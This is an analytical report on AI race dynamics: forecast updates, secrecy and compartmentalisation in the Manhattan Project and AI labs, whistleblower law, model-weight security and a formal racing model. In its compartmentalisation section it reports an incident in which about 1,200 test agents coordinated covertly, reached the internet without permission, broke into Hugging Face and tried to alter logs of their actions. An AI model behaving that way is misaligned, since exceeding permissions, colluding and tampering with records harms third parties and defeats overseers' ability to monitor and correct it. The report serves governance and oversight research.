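Role-play can't show how often real leaders would race or cooperate. People who spend a day playing an AI war game probably take fast AI progress more seriously than the average minister does, and they know that nobody will die or lose an election. The designers also have to write rules for how quickly AI improves and whether alignment works, and those rules may decide the ending before play starts. Playing the same game 43 times reduces the effect of who happens to take part, but it doesn't correct errors in the rules. A better test would give the same crisis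 to groups with different backgrounds, vary one assumption at a time and record the decisions.

### How has AI 2027 held up?

The technical forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have held up fairly well. *AI 2027* cited METR's finding that the length of coding tasks AI can handle had been doubling every four months since 2024. Tadepalli later gave a similar doubling time of 131 days. Growth appears faster in GO-Science's figures, which rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Doubling every four months would have given only about three and a half hours. However, comparing just two points can exaggerate a trend, and these are well-defined software tasks.

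The story was also right that companies would use AI heavily in their own research and hold back some of their best models. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026, which is roughly what happened.

AI 2027's political predictions have been less accurate. In the scenario, China's leader starts nationalising AI research in mid-2026, but by December there was no sign of this or of a central pool of compute. The Pentagon began buying from the leading companies in mid-2025, earlier than in the scenario, and by February 2026 it was threatening one of them. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company, has a much easier relationship with Washington. No real company has OpenBrain's clear lead over its rivals.

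A good record up to 2026 gives only modest support to AI 2027's later predictions, because the ones that have come true needed the fewest assumptions about governments or an intelligence explosion. AI 2027 said when it was published that its forecast for the two years before 2027 mostly extended straight lines on graphs, and that 2027 was much harder to predict because AI would start to affect its own progress. It said events in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than it described.

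### The forecasts of November 2026

The title of AI 2027 misled many readers about when its authors expected AGI. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and in July 2025 the group revised its model, which moved the forecast another year and a half later.

Forecast dates started moving closer again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had become unhappy with relying on METR's time horizons because nobody knows what horizon an automated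 coder would need. They added estimates based on how much AI speeds up engineers and on AI companies' revenue.

The forecasts changed sharply on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

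Their main reason was a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese report on the update, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests since October 2025, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times the old pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

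Together, these figures imply that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A rough check gives a smaller gap. The story's multipliers apply only to algorithms, which supply about half of all progress, so a multiplier of m makes overall progress (m + 1)/2 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, m must be about 2.4, which OpenBrain passes around January 2027, some three months after METR's estimate.

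The uncertainty is much larger than either gap. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, the low end gives an m of about 1.5. OpenBrain had reached that in early 2026, so reality would be behind the story. The high end gives an m of about 4.2, slightly more than OpenBrain has in March 2027.

The evidence also comes from only one company, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in October. The public version of METR's report omits its reasons for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and the 80% is an acknowledged guess. An acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, and AI is a plausible main cause. Moving a median forward by a year or more on this evidence is defensible, but the change would depend heavily on a number that outsiders can't check.

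### Four decisions that keep coming up

Companies in these storylines nearly always use a new model for research at once, and usually nobody treats this as a decision. Internal use needs no product launch, and in *Take-off* FrontierAI skips the time-consuming safeguards because the public will never use the model. Waiting would also shrink a company's lead. When DeepCent is two months behind, a month of testing gives up half of that lead. But the new model then helps build and check its own successor, so any hidden flaw in it becomes harder to find with each round.

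OpenBrain tells the government early, mainly because the executive branch is the only body that could stop it. Telling officials can bring protection from spies, but in *Arms race* a single demonstration sets off a secret national project and then a Chinese one. The choice of what to demonstrate may matter as much as the decision to give a demonstration, because officials in both stories see a hacking tool first and treat AI as a weapon from then on.

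**Whether to merge projects.** The scenarios differ more on the timing of this decision than on that of any other. *Arms race* begins with a merger, to get ahead of China. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the merger comes late, to win back time that OpenBrain has spent on safety. This late merger depends on the cooperation of the losing companies' leaders, who accept token payments, agree not to sue and get positions in the merged project. Without their cooperation, legal obstacles could easily delay a forced merger beyond the months in which it would help.

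**Whether to slow down when warning signs appear.** In every version, the signs are ambiguous and appear when the rival is close and the AI is already doing most of the work. In *AI 2027*, Safer-1 is less than a third as fast as Agent-4, so caution means losing much of that speed even when it succeeds. *AI 2027* favours the choice to slow down but doesn't recommend either ending as a plan. In July 2026 the *AI 2027* team called for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which would spread the transition over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The committee in the scenario had no such agreement and had never settled what evidence would be enough to make it stop.

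## What does compartmentalisation do to research and to oversight?

In *AI 2027*, the public only learns that Agent-4 may be dangerous because a whistleblower leaks a memo. Compartmentalisation makes leaks like this more important, because it limits who can notice a problem and who hears about it.

An organisation that compartmentalises its work usually combines several measures. A clearance means that officials have checked a person's background and trust them with secrets up to a certain level, but the person can see a particular secret only if they are also on its need-to-know list. Managers may also put teams in separate buildings, use code names and control who attends which meetings. AI companies have copied some of these measures. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI staff working on the model later called o1 had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent"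 before discussing the project with them in shared parts of the office.

### What Groves wanted and what Los Alamos resisted

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else. He thought the rule also kept scientists working on the bomb instead of following their curiosity. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were helping to make.

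Groves later listed aims for the security measures besides stopping enemy spies, such as keeping the work from Congress and limiting discussion of the bomb's use to a small group of officials. The measures therefore also kept out people who might have supervised the project.

The physicists Robert Oppenheimer wanted for the bomb-design laboratory at Los Alamos objected to working in sealed groups, because nobody could tell in advance whose result would solve someone else's problem. The compromise was tight security around the laboratory and fairly free discussion inside it. Groves disliked but tolerated a weekly colloquium on the whole project, which scientists with the right badge could attend.

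This openness probably helped in the summer of 1944, when measurements showed that the planned plutonium bomb wouldn't work. Within weeks, Oppenheimer had reorganised the laboratory around implosion, a different design that a small group there had been studying for a year. Moving so many people so quickly would have been harder if few of them had known about implosion.

The physicist Richard Feynman described a danger created by stricter secrecy rules at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers didn't know what they were handling. A visitor from Los Alamos found workers storing enriched uranium in ways that risked a chain reaction, partly because they didn't know that a much smaller amount is dangerous when dissolved in water. Los Alamos had to insist that the army let Feynman explain the physics, and the plant's engineers then redesigned the storage.

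The delay caused by secrecy is harder to estimate. Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by about 18 months, because different groups held facts that nobody put together. Szilard was a bitter opponent of Groves and had no way of testing this figure. The project took less than three years from Groves's appointment to the first explosion, so compartmentalisation didn't stop a project with enough money and people from working fast.

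Germany and Japan seem to have learned little of value about the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union learned a great deal. According to the army's official history, there were more than 1,500 cases of secret information reaching unauthorised people. Two of the most important Soviet sources, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were physicists inside Los Alamos, so Groves had reason to dislike open discussion there. But Fuchs worked on implosion, so he would have known much of what he passed on even under stricter rules.

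### Patent secrecy in the same war

The best quantitative evidence on how secrecy affects innovation comes from the Second World War, though it doesn't cover the atomic bomb. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies roughly 11,200 secrecy orders issued by the US Patent Office. While an order lasted, the inventor couldn't get a patent or tell anyone about the invention without permission. The orders covered about one in every 25 patent applications during the war, and more than half of those for radar and cryptography in the peak years. Any one of four agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it.

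Officials chose important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing them with other patents would be misleading. Gross relied on the government's cancellation of nearly all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, when inventions from 1940 had often been secret for years but those from 1945 for only a few months. For each year, he compared secret patents with others of the same type, then checked whether the secret ones did worse when secrecy had lasted longer. He measured follow-on invention by how often later patents cited them.

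Across all patents, Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on whether they were later cited, but there was an effect among firms that had no contract with the government's wartime research office. Relative to comparable patents, these firms' secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The missing citations were mainly from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and the difference then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work rather than preventing it.

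Some firms also changed what they worked on. Gross's estimates imply that a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than one with almost no secret applications. The drop was 40 points for firms without a government contract, and it was still visible in the late 1950s. Firms with contracts showed no clear effect. Some of the firms without contracts may have kept inventing without applying for patents.

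The orders kept technical ideas out of print. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only from 1945. This method can't detect what spies learned. Gross also couldn't establish the effect on invention as a whole, because the fields with the most secrecy were growing quickly both before and after the war.

### Would AI research suffer in the same way?

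Gross measured secrecy between organisations, while Groves and the Los Alamos scientists argued about secrecy within one. Gross found no effect of secrecy on how often firms cited their own patents, which suggests that they could still build on what they knew. Contractors could also get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. A leading AI company can similarly use a secret method in its next model without selling it. Closing off frontier research would therefore probably hurt universities and smaller companies more than the leader.

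The secret patents from 1940 were published about two and a half years later than comparable ones, and the rest of the economy eventually caught up. A fast takeoff could be over in less than two and a half years.

Inside a project, AI agents could greatly reduce the delays that Szilard complained about. A company could give an AI system access to every compartment and run thousands of copies of it, so that one team's results could reach another team without any person knowing both teams' work. Compartmentalisation would still slow research while people did most of the high-level planning, as they did at OpenAI in 2026. If agents took over the planning too, a small group could run the research quickly while everyone else knew little about it. Compartmentalisation would then slow research less than it did in the 1940s, but it could do more damage to oversight, because the company could do the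 work without telling many people.

A company might also want to separate its agents so that they can't combine to do harm. Chan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This is only one incident, but it is a reason not to assume that rules designed for people with clearances will hold for software that can search for ways round them.

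### What colleagues can't catch

Compartmentalisation first worsens decisions inside the project about whether to trust a result, continue a training run or give a new model more access, because other researchers who might spot a mistake can't see the work. Safety staff need to know how a model was trained as well as how it behaves, since a change in training can make its reasoning harder to monitor. If they learn about the change only after the company has built the model into its research, the change is hard to reverse.

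A dispute at OpenAI shows how information rules can interfere with this work even without formal clearances. Around 1 October 2026, the company dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

OpenAI said it had dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it didn't connect to METR or the break-in (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a memo that the company gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that OpenAI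 doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang's stated offence was reading an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety committees, says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

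OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly right. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, so someone could have broken a rule while trying in good faith to do the job. OpenAI says the violations went beyond work with outside evaluators, which fits either good-faith mistakes or more serious misconduct.

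The letter mainly warns that employees who can't tell what is allowed will stop raising problems or talking to outside experts. This could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals. The evidence that it has happened comes mostly from the three researchers, who have an obvious interest in the dispute. Their request for clear written rules on working with outside organisations seems sensible whichever account is right, since these would also help the company protect real secrets.

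### What governments can't see

Governments have to decide whether to race, when to intervene and how much to spend on defences. The Manhattan Project kept even senior politicians from the information they needed for such decisions. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about the project's plants, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the inquiry. Truman learned what the plants were for only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before he used the bomb. In July, 70 project scientists signed a petition asking him not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused public terms of surrender, but he didn't see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

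Secrecy can also keep a race going after the reason for it has gone. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and officials pressed him not to tell his colleagues why. But other scientists there had access to much the same information and stayed, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation, and people who have put years into a project may simply not want to stop.

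In the late 1950s, secret American estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about 40. The government classified the new estimate above Top Secret, which limited how many people could learn that the "missile gap" was imaginary. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, later wrote that "my clearances had been my undoing". He and his colleagues had trusted the earlier figures partly because they were secret. Better secret intelligence eventually corrected the error, so the lesson is that governments need people with access who are free to disagree, not that they should avoid secrets.

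Companies hold most of the information about AI. Chan and colleagues found that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which measurements to report. To estimate whether an intelligence explosion is likely, officials would need to know how companies divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute to run AI systems that do research. To notice one starting, they would need figures on how much research AI does and how fast algorithms are improving. They would also need to know about incidents involving internal models and how companies decide to give those models wider access.

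Without this information, a government might wait for a striking public release before acting. By then, the company could already have used the model to build a better one. Chan and colleagues propose standard reports to governments and independent auditors, which wouldn't require companies to publish their methods.

### What the public and other states can't see

Most people judge AI by the models they can use. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

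Mills's anonymous sources gave no measurement of the gap, and worried employees may be more likely than others to talk to a reporter. But there is also public evidence of a gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. Outsiders learned about these abilities because the companies chose to show them or, with the Hugging Face break-in, because something went wrong.

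The same release delay leaves the public further behind when progress is faster. Suppose companies release models six months after they start using them internally. If AI improves at ten times its previous pace, those six months contain what used to be five years of progress. People preparing for cyberattacks or job losses would be planning for models far less capable than the ones companies were already using.

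Keeping a dangerous model internal protects people from outsiders who would misuse it, but not from the model's own behaviour or the company's use of it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had already warned in 2025 that a company might lose control of a model by using it to develop other AI systems, or that someone might gather a great deal of power in secret. It found hardly any governance aimed specifically at internal use of highly advanced models.

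Secrecy is a harder problem for foreign governments than for the public, because they have to decide whether to race, steal or negotiate without knowing how far ahead the leader is. They could end up racing against a model that doesn't exist. A leader that had stopped training would also struggle to prove it, since a pause looks much like a secret project from outside. Publishing some test results could reduce this uncertainty, but it would also confirm to rivals what is possible, as the bombing of Hiroshima did.

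### Can whistleblowers fill the gap?

An employee who sees a danger can try to tell someone outside the compartment. But ordinary US whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, and many of the risks from advanced AI aren't illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The law gave him little help, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

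Even when the law protects someone, retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. After the October dismissals, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

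California has partly closed the legal gap. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. But a state law like this would be much less useful if the federal government classified the work.

People who work on classified projects can't safely go to the press, because the Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. They have to use official channels. Under a 1998 law, staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern seems credible before it goes to the agency's head and then to Congress. The definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A report that an AI project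 was hiding failed safety tests would probably qualify, but a complaint that the project was moving too fast might not.

Senior officials can also block a whistleblower's complaint. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, after Justice Department lawyers concluded that it wasn't an urgent concern. Whistleblowers have some legal protection against losing their clearance in retaliation, but courts are very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions, and someone without a clearance can't do the job. Without an authorised way to reach Congress, the people best placed to report a danger in a secret AI project would have to stay silent or risk prison. The project would therefore need its own route to members of Congress with the right clearances and enough technical help to understand what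 they heard.

### When is secrecy worth it?

Some information is dangerous to publish. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that very pure graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own tests that graphite was unsuitable, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German programme, which had other problems, but withholding the result did the Americans very little harm. The AI equivalent might be a training method that lets a small group build a very dangerous model cheaply. Keeping it secret wouldn't stop others from finding it, but could give defenders time to prepare.

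Secrecy can also preserve a lead that a developer might spend on safety. If a rival can copy every advance immediately, a developer that pauses for three months falls three months behind. If it is six months ahead and its secrets hold, it can pause and still be in front. There is some evidence that companies will give up time, since Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training a model to improve security. But a lead makes caution affordable without making it likely, and the leader could just as easily use the time to get further ahead. (Whether AI companies could keep such secrets from a determined state is a separate problem.)

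Both arguments support keeping weights and dangerous methods from outsiders. They give much less reason to keep safety staff from knowing how a model was trained, or to keep elected officials from learning what it can do. Each extra person with access adds some risk of a leak, as Fuchs and Hall showed, so a project can't tell everyone. It could still put safety researchers and a few outside reviewers on the need-to-know list from the start. OpenAI did something like this after the Hugging Face break-in, when it let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records. Their report revealed much about the scale of the attack, but they called their investigation "brief", and they had access only because OpenAI agreed to give it.

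## Could model weights and research secrets be protected?

Leading American companies' security in December 2026 probably couldn't keep out a determined state. How much this matters depends on what a rival takes and whether it has the chips to use it.

### What is there to steal?

Stealing weights is the quickest way to catch up. A rival that copies the leader's newest model and has enough hardware to run it also gets the leader's best automated AI researcher, so the whole lead briefly disappears. But the rival still has to build the next model. In the growth model described earlier, a rival with a quarter of the leader's research compute improves its software at 44% of the leader's pace if λ is 0.6, and at 25% if λ is 1. If the leader's efficiency triples every year, the leader will be about twice as efficient as the rival again within a year.

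A stolen model also goes out of date. If AI is improving at ten times its old pace and a rival needs two months to get the model working, the leader will have made as much progress in that time as used to take 20 months. During a fast takeoff, a rival would have to keep stealing models to stay level.

Algorithmic ideas keep their value longer, because they improve every model the rival trains. Researchers told Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, that some individual ideas could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. If efficiency normally triples every year, a tenfold gain is worth about two years of progress. Ideas that good must be rare, though, or efficiency would rise much faster than it does. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a company can't isolate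 ideas in one file as it can with weights. The ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

A researcher who changes employer brings ideas and a sense of which experiments failed. One recruit seldom knows everything, so hiring one probably saves a rival months rather than years. Obtaining training data seems to save less time. Dean expected the leading company to spend 20% of its compute on generating data, so an equally large rival that obtained the data without generating it would have a quarter more compute for everything else. At Dean's forecast growth rate, that would save about two months.

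Smuggling chips wouldn't give a rival the leader's research secrets, but with just over a fifth more compute than the leader, the rival could make up the six-month delay in the earlier examples. It would first have to match the leader's stock of chips, which would mean smuggling a large number.

Rivals can also imitate a public model without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers. This technique is called distillation. In September 2026 American security agencies said that six Chinese AI firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). But rivals can distill a model this way only after its release, so if a company uses its models internally for six months first, a rival that relies on imitation stays at least six months behind.

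### How secure are the leading companies?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the strongest attack each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
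| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The gap between levels 3 and 4 may be smaller in practice, because states often train or back criminal groups, according to intelligence officials who spoke to Harris and Harris. The levels cover only model weights. In July 2026, RAND proposed a separate set of five levels for protecting ideas.

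When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its new standard did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that Anthropic still called sophisticated state attackers "out of scope" for its safeguards in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic also said that its security wasn't good enough for its more capable models, and that no frontier developer met the necessary standard.

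The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* reports that on 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, agreed on the record. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact level, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point in August.

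The companies are trying to make spying harder. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for threats from its own staff. Anthropic also told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities. Better vetting helps against such applicants, but it doesn't fix insecure hardware.

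### What would the highest level cost?

At level 5, a company would keep its weights on a completely isolated network, inspect devices routinely and use formally verified hardware for key components. Harris and Harris think the parts would have to be American-made or trusted enough for highly classified work, whereas today's data centres contain many Chinese parts. A security expert told them that even level 4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". Level 5 would almost certainly require new data centres, which are among an AI company's largest expenses, but Harris and Harris don't give a total price.

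On that estimate, a company that started work on level 4 in December 2026 would finish between June and December 2028 at the earliest. The AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human researchers in 2027, so the protection could easily come too late. AI might speed up the programming, but it can't do much to speed up the construction.

Research would also slow down. Staff would lose much of their freedom to use open-source software, and the company would have to check their families, travel and personal devices. One senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at the leading laboratories came from abroad. Strict vetting could therefore exclude many of the best people. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for level 5, aims for rules that interfere less with researchers' productivity.

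A rough calculation shows why companies hesitate to adopt strict security. Suppose it slows research by 20% for two years, a delay of nearly five months. If the company has a six-month lead and a theft would erase all of it, even perfect security preserves more of the lead on average only if the chance of theft without it is above 80%. With a 12-month lead, the threshold falls to 40%.

This leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else, which gives governments a strong reason to demand more security than companies would choose. Nevo also argues, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that market forces won't solve the problem alone. Companies will still accept some delay to improve security. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay to Anthropic's next model was due to last six weeks, and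 that its chief executive said it could go on if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. A six-week delay is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead.

### Are the laboratories already penetrated?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris say that all the American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to their secrets. The Harrises run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks, and the State Department paid for one of their earlier reports. They know many people in the field, but they have a commercial interest in officials taking the threat seriously.

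The Harrises interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory staff, former intelligence officers and special forces operators, and inspected a data centre. Most of the interviewees are anonymous. The most direct support for the claim is the opinion of one former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence. Insiders had also told the Harrises that states regularly stole model weights. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together could have let someone steal the company's most valuable model, and said they went unfixed for months.

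The public cases they cite are real thefts and attempted thefts. In one, a former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. None of the cases shows that a state obtained the weights of a leading model. The claim that China should be presumed to know every American algorithmic secret is a planning assumption, and they acknowledge that they don't know specifically which Chinese companies received the secrets.

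The Harrises also removed a lot from the published version, including details of how to damage data centres, the name of a laboratory and parts of their recommendations. They randomised the length of the gaps, so readers can't tell how much is missing. The redactions make the argument harder to check, although publishing instructions for sabotage would be irresponsible.

The lag of China's best public models could mean either that China doesn't have the secrets or that it doesn't have enough chips to use them. Chinese intelligence seems likely to have had some access to at least one leading company, but the evidence that it has access to all of them, and to everything they know, is much weaker.

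### What did the Soviet Union gain from Los Alamos?

Los Alamos was a single closed project in a remote place, with army guards and censored mail. The Soviet Union still had several sources inside, including Fuchs, Hall and David Greenglass, a machinist. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was a close copy of it.

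In 1951 a congressional committee concluded that spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months in building an atomic bomb. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies a saving of two to three years. The actual American lead was just over four years. On these estimates, spying shortened the lead by between a quarter and two-fifths.

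Klaus Fuchs's spying at Los Alamos didn't save the Soviet Union more time because it still had to find uranium and build reactors. A shortage of chips might hold back someone who steals AI technology in the same way. But Fuchs stole instructions, which Soviet engineers took four years to turn into a bomb. Someone who steals weights gets a finished model, so Los Alamos is a better guide to the theft of ideas than to the theft of models.

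### Is one project easier to defend than several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out the security case for a merger and the objections to it. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and probably better access to government help. But it would also be a more valuable target. Merging might lead China to attack harder and earlier, before the new defences were ready, and a big enough project could have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones.

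The number of projects matters because a thief needs to succeed only once. If three equally advanced companies each have a 30% chance of losing their weights, and the thefts are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. A merged project would be safer even if its chance of theft were twice as high, at 60%. But the companies use similar software and suppliers, so one weakness could expose them all. If the thefts always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 30%, and merging would reduce it only by making the weights harder to steal. A merged project would also hold all three companies' best ideas, so a single theft could do more damage.

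A merger wouldn't quickly reduce the number of sites, either. The companies' chips would still be in their existing data centres, and Harris and Harris say that owners probably can't upgrade those buildings to the highest level of security. The advantage would come later, if the project built new data centres.

Government involvement does not guarantee security. According to The Jerusalem Post, the *New York Times* reported in December 2026 that hackers with suspected links to China had breached sensitive CIA and FBI networks, though Reuters couldn't verify this. The government could protect several companies without merging them, by sharing threat intelligence and requiring high security standards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a central project have a detailed plan for what to do if someone steals its weights.

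Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more to keep AI from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and a strong reason to keep trying. This seems right, so the security argument for a merger is stronger if the main worry is terrorists or small states getting a dangerous model than if the aim is to preserve an American lead.

### What does leakage do to the race?

If a rival can steal whatever the leader builds, the leader gains less by building it first. Harris and Harris write that until the laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". An American government that believed this would have good reason to put security before speed. Companies might not slow down, though, because they are also competing for customers, and they wouldn't necessarily lose customers if a foreign state stole their work.

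Leakage also takes away the time that a lead could give a developer for safety work, since someone might steal the model during a pause. Forethought argues that better security therefore increases the effective lead and probably reduces racing.

A rival that has kept up cheaply through theft or imitation, however, would have to spend more on its own research once those routes closed, and it might see the new security as preparation for a sprint. China has already threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

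The leader may not know how much of its lead is left. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month, and the spy Klaus Fuchs didn't confess until January 1950. A government that overestimated its AI lead in the same way could plan years of careful testing when its rival already had the model.

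## Does racing make it likelier that people lose control of AI?

Racing could make loss of control more likely if preventing it takes time. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. A developer that thinks a rival is weeks behind may skip tests that it would have time to run if it thought it was years ahead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model that most later work builds on.

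### A model of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's ability, c, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of caution, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Going from complete safety to no precautions therefore raises a team's score as much as one extra unit of ability would, which is a relatively small gain if μ is large.

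The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the level of caution that serves it best given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With n teams, this equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

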